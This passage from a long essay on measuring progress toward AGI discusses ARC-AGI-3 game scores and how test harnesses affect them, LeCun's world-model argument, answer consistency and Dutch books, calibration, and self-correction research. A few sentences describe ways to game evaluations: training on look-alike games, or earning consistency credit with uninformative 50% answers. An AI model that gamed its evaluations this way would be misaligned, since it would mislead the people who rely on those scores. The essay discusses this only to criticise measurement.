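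where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, and a player who skips the last of five levels can get at most 67% for the game.

ARC Prize's claim that the games are 100% solvable by humans is easy to misread. In its data for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The forum commenter momom2 called the comparison between humans at 100% and AI under 1% "basically p-hacking", because the baseline includes only people who succeeded and the squared formula penalizes anyone slower. The criticism of the slogan is fair, but humans still did much better than AI in spring 2026. OpenAI's *How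 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person in the study would have scored 48% on the public games. The best model at launch scored 0.5% on a private set of 55 games. If each game had six levels, the model could have earned that score by finishing only the easy first level of about six games at human speed.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

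These are some of the main results on that private set. The standard harness is the same minimal interface for every model. The last column gives results with a harness that uses the developer's own features for carrying the model's earlier work forward.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's context features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
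| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the two November models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Not every recent model scores this high. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 5.8% on the games, so finding a rule in prepared examples seems easier than finding it by experiment.

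ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why these two spring models had scored below half a percent. Usually the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule they could use. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen the bucket turn by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

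Winning a level could also reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but didn't commit to any.

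GPT-5.5's indecision may have another cause. OpenAI reported in July that when the model's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, the standard harness was deleting its private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. If GPT-5.5 played under the same conditions, the harness may partly explain why it kept reopening settled questions.

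The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 pictures, but some levels take a person about 50 moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

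OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. An earlier experiment shows why. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Much of the first score reflected the researchers' understanding of the games.

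### Reasoning, memory or lost thoughts?

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
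| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The model was the same, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain that gap. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two numbers came from different harnesses. Even on the standard harness, though, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so most of the improvement came with the new model.

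The published results don't show whether Astra needed a better record of the game or access to its earlier thinking, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score with only one of the two features turned on. The bottom row suggests that the record matters. If "none" really means that the model did no private reasoning, there was nothing private to retain, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from something else, probably the way OpenAI's harness handles long histories. The standard column suggests that lost thinking matters too, because low effort did worse than none. With private reasoning turned off, the model may work things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it may do that work privately and lose it.

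Perception is another possible explanation. Models usually receive the grid as thousands of numbers, while people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on these games. That may be true of weaker systems, but it can't explain much of Astra's gap, because a model that couldn't make sense of the grids would have failed with either harness.

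Astra could therefore infer rules and goals well, but it was much worse at choosing what to write down for later. ARC Prize considers this a real weakness and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. But the people in the study had no notepad and didn't need one, because they could remember their thoughts between moves, so the harness that preserves reasoning is fairer for comparing AI with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models. Its results also matter for an agent that manages someone's travel for a year, which will eventually have to decide what to keep. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to keep.

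### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the leading models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need far more exploration than people even when it won.

The runs also give direct evidence that Astra built world models. It invented a compact notation for where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps to take next. When it could run code, it wrote a separate program for each part of a maze game (walls, fights and moving guards), and another to check its predictions against what happened. Opus 4.7 had needed such a check when it won a level for the wrong reason.

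The result is less clearly human-level by Chollet's definition, because the score counts experience within a game but ignores the knowledge a player brings to it. Astra had far more training than any person could get in a lifetime. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could also train a model on large numbers of similar games without the score revealing it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the private games make it harder to benefit from such training. OpenAI also says that Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends, though familiarity with the original game may have helped.

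The scoring rules also don't count the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. People still learn the games at a much lower cost, though not in fewer moves.

When OpenAI released Astra, it suggested that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. ARC Prize had already said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. A closed game has a fixed set of rules and a definite way to win. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single careful experiment can settle a rule. By contrast, the ferry company's website might reject a card because the card is invalid, the bank is slow or someone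 else has just taken the last cabin, and the agent can't tell which from one failed payment. The games also pause while the player thinks and often allow moves to be undone. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 that tests whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### LeCun's case for another kind of world model

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong way to build this ability for the physical world. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that a system needs to predict what the world will be like after it acts, so that it can plan by comparing the results of different actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build such systems, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

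French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* gives the technical part of LeCun's argument. A language model chooses the next word from a limited list, so it can give each option a probability. No such list exists for the next frame of a video, and most of the fine detail is unpredictable. Someone who knocks over a cup of coffee can predict that it will spill, but not where each drop will land. LeCun says that video generators invent plausible details. His alternative, JEPA, converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts at that level, so it can predict the spill without predicting where each drop lands.

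He also estimates that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of data that reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, that is about 1.7 megabytes per waking second. The comparison makes it plausible that text leaves out a lot about the physical world. It is weaker evidence about which source is more useful, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people have already chosen what to put into words.

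Astra's games show that LeCun is wrong if he means that language models can't form world models at all. But he has often claimed only that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI, for example in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). Astra is weak evidence against that claim, because developers now do much more than scale up text prediction, including training models to reason.

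The games also don't test his point about continuous physical reality, because they have 16 colours, separate turns and no randomness. A few lines of symbols can describe a whole game exactly, but no such description exists for wet laundry or a crowded pavement.

Robotics is a better test, and so far its results support LeCun's side less than his confidence would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on a preview of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are useless outside text. But Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks, and how much the result matters depends on how much the models controlled. Choosing to pick up a cup requires much less physical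 prediction than guiding the fingers around it. In support of his own approach, LeCun says that AMI's V-JEPA models can spot physically impossible events in video. That ability demonstrates some knowledge of physics but doesn't require the system to choose an action.

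## Consistency: whether answers agree with one another

Consistency, which neither of the two main lists of abilities includes, means that a system's answers agree with one another. Without it, the traveller can't rely on what her agent tells her. Researchers test it in four ways. Suppose she asks her agent about the last ferry on Friday:

- On repeated tries, she asks in two separate conversations whether the ferry runs and gets the same answer.
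- After a rewording, "Is there a late boat on Friday?" gets the same answer as "Does Friday's last ferry run?"
- The answers can all be true together. If the agent gives the ferry a 70% chance of running, it gives it a 30% chance of not running.
- The agent's beliefs change properly when new information arrives. If the company cancels the ferry, the agent stops promising a Friday arrival, but it keeps her Saturday museum ticket if a morning ferry still gets her there in time.

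If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may all be wrong. An agent that relies on last year's timetable could pass all four tests and still send her to an empty pier. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly consistent.

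### Right once or right every time

Two measures separate what a system can do from what it does reliably. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If every try has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With a single try, both equal ordinary accuracy. With more tries, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

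Two systems with the same accuracy can have different values of pass^k. Suppose systems A and B both average 97%. System A has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it tries, so its pass^5, the chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row, is 86% (0.97⁵). System B always fails the same 3% of questions and always answers the rest correctly, so its pass^5 is still 97%.

B is more consistent, but A's errors are easier to correct. If A answers each question five times and a program picks the most common answer, that answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. This method doesn't help B, which gives five wrong answers to any question it can't do, though B's users can learn which questions not to give it.

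Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of tries. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The estimate of accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. The models had no tools and answered every question six times. The strictest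 score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, a total of 16 correct answers.

The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict score. These are the results for those five and two others:

| Model | One try | Four of four tries on one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
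| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is much more like system B than system A. If it had a 2.2% chance of failing each question on each try, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. If it instead always failed the same 2.2% of questions, those 12 questions would fall in at most 12 families, and its strict score would be at least 91%. Its actual strict score was 92.4%, so nearly all of its failures come from a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes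 got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family of questions. But a model can meet this very lenient standard while always failing three of the four questions in a family. Astra's remaining failures look like small, fixed gaps in its skills that asking again won't fix.

The variants may also be less alike than they were meant to be. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The human testers answered only the original questions, so nobody knows whether people would also find that variant harder.

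The exam's failure rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the team chose questions that target known weak spots. They started from the kinds of mistakes that people had mocked on social media, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries, and the variants had to pass a similar test. Four people then tried each original with only pen and paper, and the team dropped any that fewer than three of them solved. The comparison between models is fairer, because 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished writing questions.

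Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture caused 31%, and miscounting objects caused 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the exam, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and got a similar share for perception, 72%. More reasoning helps little with such errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score on mathematics and symbol manipulation rose from 55% to 98%, but its vision score rose only from 67% to 70%.

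So the exam is weaker evidence about reasoning than its headline suggests. Astra's strict score on mathematics and symbols was 98%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing a detail the team had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors recall the old complaint about pattern matching, and models made similar ones on the kiwi problem in 2024, but they are now a small share of all errors.

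### Forecasts and guaranteed losses

We can check whether two forecasts contradict each other before we know whether either is right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for the probability that women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and separately for the probability that they won't. The two probabilities must sum to one. Across 175 such pairs, the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 11% of cases for GPT-4 and 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

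Other checks used rewordings and quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, for example, so a forecast for 2040 shouldn't be slower than one for 2036. GPT-4 did worst on a check based on Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. It failed in 59% of cases, but here a gap of 0.04 between the two sides was enough for a failure, so this figure isn't comparable with the 11%.

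An inconsistent forecaster can accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the traveller's agent puts the chance that the ferry runs at 60% and the chance that it doesn't at 50%. It should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the ferry runs, and 50 cents fair for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not the ferry runs. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that forecasts allow a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all.

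Andrews and Sarkar searched for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, against 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 possible outcomes the next day. In one case, the model gave a 40% chance that the stock would fall by up to one standard deviation and a 38.33% chance that it would stay flat or rise by less than one. It gave an 81.67% chance that either would happen, when the first two probabilities add up to 78.33%. A trader who used these probabilities as prices could buy tickets paying $1 on each of the two narrower outcomes, sell the model a $1 ticket on the wider one, and make 3.3 cents whatever the stock did, because the payouts always cancel.

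The profit a trader could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents per ticket for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less. Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than the newer Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test covered only one kind of question and used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking might not hold for other questions or settings.

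Randomness explains little of the inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five tries 95% of the time, which makes it very consistent by the first of the four tests, but its answers still contradicted one another. Remarks irrelevant to the forecast made the inconsistency worse. The guaranteed profit rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70% or that they had had coffee.

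When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in a single prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B seems able to make its forecasts agree when the questions appear together. In separate conversations, it has no access to its earlier answers and doesn't work out the related forecasts for itself. Similarly, models could reverse a fact or combine two facts when the facts were in the prompt, but often failed when they had to recall them from training.

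Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks and found that models passing more of them generally forecast better. The check most closely correlated with accuracy, on conditional probabilities, had a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. They then built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

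A forecaster can pass some of these checks by answering 50% to every question. Its probabilities for an event and its negation then sum to one, and its answers to reworded questions always agree. But it fails the check on conditional probabilities. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance that both happen should be 25%, yet this forecaster answers 50%. A developer who trained a model on only a few checks could reward uninformative answers like these.

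### When the evidence changes

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the standard theory of belief revision, which dates from 1985. Under this theory, a reasoner who learns something new first gives up whatever conflicts with it and then adds it, so the whole set of beliefs stays consistent. Deciding how much to give up is hard. A reasoner who threw out every other belief would also end up consistent, so a fair test needs some cases where the conclusion should change and others where it should stay the same.

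*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, called Belief-R. A model is told that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. The model is then given a third statement. "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library" is meant to cast doubt on the conclusion, since the library might close, while a similar statement about having textbooks to read is meant to leave the conclusion in place. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case, and none of the roughly 30 models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored above about 50%.

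A model that never changed its answer would also get 50%, because it would be right only when the conclusion should stay the same. But the answer key doesn't always follow strict logic. The test asks what must follow if all the statements are true, and the first two statements guarantee that the woman still studies late. The expected answers come from a vote among five people, and Wilie and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four agreed. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't read conditionals the way people do, which matters in conversation but isn't always a logical error.

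Reviews still rely on this test. For example, Akinrele and colleagues cited it in August 2026 as evidence that models struggle to revise their conclusions, but gave no newer results for the strongest systems.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) avoids the problem of interpretation. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw the priority. Ten small open models almost always chose correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they kept B only 47% of the time. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93% of the time. The models seemed to assume that losing one reason for an answer made it wrong, even when another reason still supported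 it.

Unlike many of the 2024 models, which changed their answers too rarely, these models change theirs too readily, so neither group was checking what the remaining evidence supported. Having the models write a short explanation first raised the 47% to 75%, and training them on the task helped more. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested small models by changing one premise of a logic problem, and found both faults along with a third. Some models kept the old answer, some switched to "uncertain", and others mostly revised correctly but sometimes declined to answer. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models, because the largest model in Park and colleagues' test had 32 billion parameters and none was a leading commercial system.

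The closest evidence for those comes from questions about probability. By Bayes' rule, two independent findings together should have the combined effect of each alone, in either order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this with pairs of findings that differed only in whether they supported or opposed a hypothesis. Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, was off by a factor of almost six in the odds (7.5 decibels). GPT-5.6 Sol was off by about 6% and Claude Opus 5 by about 14%.

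The order of evidence still affected the judgments of somewhat older models. In the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of a conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. This happened with every model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't stop it. The strongest models can probably revise a belief well when a question states the evidence plainly. No one has tested whether they still do so after weeks of work, when they have hundreds of earlier conclusions to keep consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, although the evidence comes from a 2024 model. Over a series of games, Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs by about the right amount early on and by too little later.

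### People are inconsistent too

It would be unfair to require perfect consistency of AGI, since AGI means matching people, and people also change their answers when someone rewords a question. Song and colleagues trace some of the models' sensitivity to order and wording to the human writing the models learned from and the human raters who helped train them.

On Humanity's First Exam, the people were right 91% of the time on the original questions that the team kept, below the single-try scores of the best five models. If their errors were random and equally likely on every question, a person would answer the same question correctly 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure this, and someone who had solved a question once would probably remember the answer. But there is no evidence that people would beat Astra's 92%.

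A system can also be inconsistent and still be far better than any person at its task. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game. In 0.6% of them, Leela's evaluation still changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). These contradictions are real errors, and one led Leela to recommend a blunder in a position from a master-level game.

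The reply is less convincing as a reason to trust AI with a job, because models fail where people don't expect them to. The exam categories that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the best categories for people and among the worst for models. An employer who checks an AI's work where a person would be likely to make mistakes will therefore often miss the AI's mistakes.

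Asking a second model helps less than it might, because models from different companies often get the same questions wrong. People share mistakes too. When four people were asked about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

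## Noticing and correcting one's own mistakes

Suppose the traveller's agent tells her that her new flight lands on Thursday, then books her hotel from Wednesday. To correct the mistake without her help, it first needs to estimate reasonably well how likely each of its answers is to be right, so that it rechecks the doubtful ones. It then has to detect that the bookings conflict, find out which date is wrong, and fix that date without disrupting anything else.

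An agent may notice a mistake without correcting it. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes a simple farming game in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote "This was a critical mistake" and correctly explained that it should have gathered gold earlier, but then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

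Psychologists would say that Haiku's monitoring worked but its control failed. Monitoring means assessing one's own thinking, and control means using that assessment to decide what to do next. Together they make up metacognition, in which Burnell and colleagues include both noticing and correcting errors. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that AI researchers use "metacognition" for anything from a confidence score to a remark about a finished answer. For each finding, they therefore ask what the model monitors and whether it acts on the result.

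### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. These are invented results for a model that answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
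| 99% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 9 points |

The model is overconfident at every level. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives the expected calibration error:

0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.9 points

A model can reduce this error to zero without showing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The model in the table got 805 answers right, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had claimed 80.5% confidence in every answer, but the traveller would not have known which ones to double-check. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) treats knowing which answers to trust as a separate ability from getting answers right. One way to measure this ability is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.70. If it claimed the same confidence every time,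 it would score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A stated confidence may also be just more text, with no influence on what the model does. zxsimon suggests inferring confidence from bets instead. Say a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. If p is the chance of being right, the expected winnings are

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that claims 60% confidence and answers anyway either doesn't mean the 60% or doesn't use it. (It might also not care about winning, which the method has to assume it does.) Christopher Ackerman used two games of this general kind in 2025 and found signs of metacognition that were limited and depended on the context, according to *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*.

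### The answer key in the 2023 experiments

In 2023 several papers reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the improvement came from the experimenters' use of the answer key. They had a model answer a question, criticise its answer, and use the criticism to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the experimenters stopped the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

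| Questions | Model | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| School maths | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Common sense | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Common sense | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, a model could turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse, which is a big advantage even for a system that can't reason at all. The common-sense questions had five options, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of them wrong. Two different random guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those errors on average, raising the score to 87.9%, nearly as high as the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached with the key.

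Without the answer key, the model could also change right answers to wrong ones, and a good model has many more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4's first answers in maths were 95.5% right, so even a perfect review could add only 4.5 points, while making one right answer in 20 wrong would lower the score by 4.8. On the common-sense questions, many wrong options sounded plausible, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards them. GPT-4 changed its answers less often. Its two-point drop on common sense is only four questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

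Huang and colleagues found other faults in the earlier evidence. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each maths problem over two rounds, producing nine responses, they answered 83.0% of problems correctly. A simple vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%. In a writing task, self-review had apparently raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the review prompt contained a better explanation of the task than the original prompt. When the original prompt included the fuller explanation, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1%.

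The title "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" was a fair description of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but it doesn't fit reasoning models well, because they learned during training to check their results.

### The same mistake in someone else's words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models that fail to correct themselves lack the knowledge or just don't use it. It puts the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already gives 3 as the answer. If the model corrects the user's mistake but not its own, the failure can't be due to a lack of arithmetic knowledge.

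He calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

Tsui measured how much less often language models reach the right answer when a mistake is their own than when it is the user's. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the mistake is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The questions ranged from trivial sums to multi-step maths. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

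Tsui's simplest remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the planted mistake, which shrank the average blind spot by 89%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% of answers right to 79%, not far below its 89% with reasoning switched on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on mistakes attributed to themselves.

Training data may explain this blind spot. People who write example answers for a model usually write them without mistakes, so the typical example in ordinary training sets contains no "wait", "but" or "hold on". The typical example had 30 of these expressions in one large collection of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first collection, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model got better at correcting mistakes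 in maths, so it probably learned a habit rather than knowledge.

The 64.5% comes from planted mistakes, which are often sillier than anything the model would write, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. The model also has to begin a reply when the mistake is in a user's message, whereas "The answer is 3" in its own output already looks like a finished reply. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these influences. He also showed models mistakes they had made and not corrected, presented as a user's, and they caught between 4% and 11% of them. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or still wasn't using it.

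Too much checking can hurt performance. In one of zxsimon's battle games, Qwen3-30B found the winning match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten more turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. By then the rules had changed, and it stuck with bad trades. His five human testers found the games trivial.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect AI to improve itself by checking its own work. They argue that most tasks are easier to check than to do, so a model that often fails at a task may still be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. It could keep trying until an attempt passes. Developers could then train it on the attempts that passed and repeat the process with the improved model.

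Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. In some cases, the reason is that nobody could have seen the error until the attempt was finished.

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9, so checking a finished grid means looking at 27 groups of nine digits and confirming that the printed digits are unchanged. Finding the solution can take a long search, and no known method is fast for every larger version of the puzzle. A mistake is therefore easy to notice but can be hard to locate. Two 7s in the same row prove that the grid is wrong without showing which 7 is wrong, and the bad guess that led to them may have come 30 cells earlier.

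The solver can get round this by starting again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 20 independent attempts will include a correct grid 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a perfect checker will identify it. This probability is the pass@k of the previous section. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 20 grids to use.

Even on puzzles like this, a model may be bad at checking solutions. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 was better at checking plans than at making them, as the argument implies, but it still got about four in ten checks wrong, which made it unreliable for choosing which plans to keep.

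A long proof is also easier to check than to find, since the reader only has to follow it. But an author who believed a false step while writing it will probably believe it again when checking, because the mistake and the check come from the same understanding of the problem. A checker's small error rate also adds up over a long proof. If it wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, it will raise about ten objections to a flawless proof of 1,000 steps, and the author has to deal with each one.

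The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing it is weakest for a business strategy. Suppose an airline asks a model whether to open a route to Reykjavik. The model can check the sums and whether the aircraft has the range. It can't check whether a rival will respond by cutting fares, and if it overlooked the rival when writing the plan, it may well do so again when reviewing it. The airline won't see the result for two years, and even then a good plan may have failed through bad luck. Judging the plan is therefore about as hard as making it, and a model trained on the plans it rated highly would learn to write plans that it rates highly, whether or not they work.

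### Borrowing a checker

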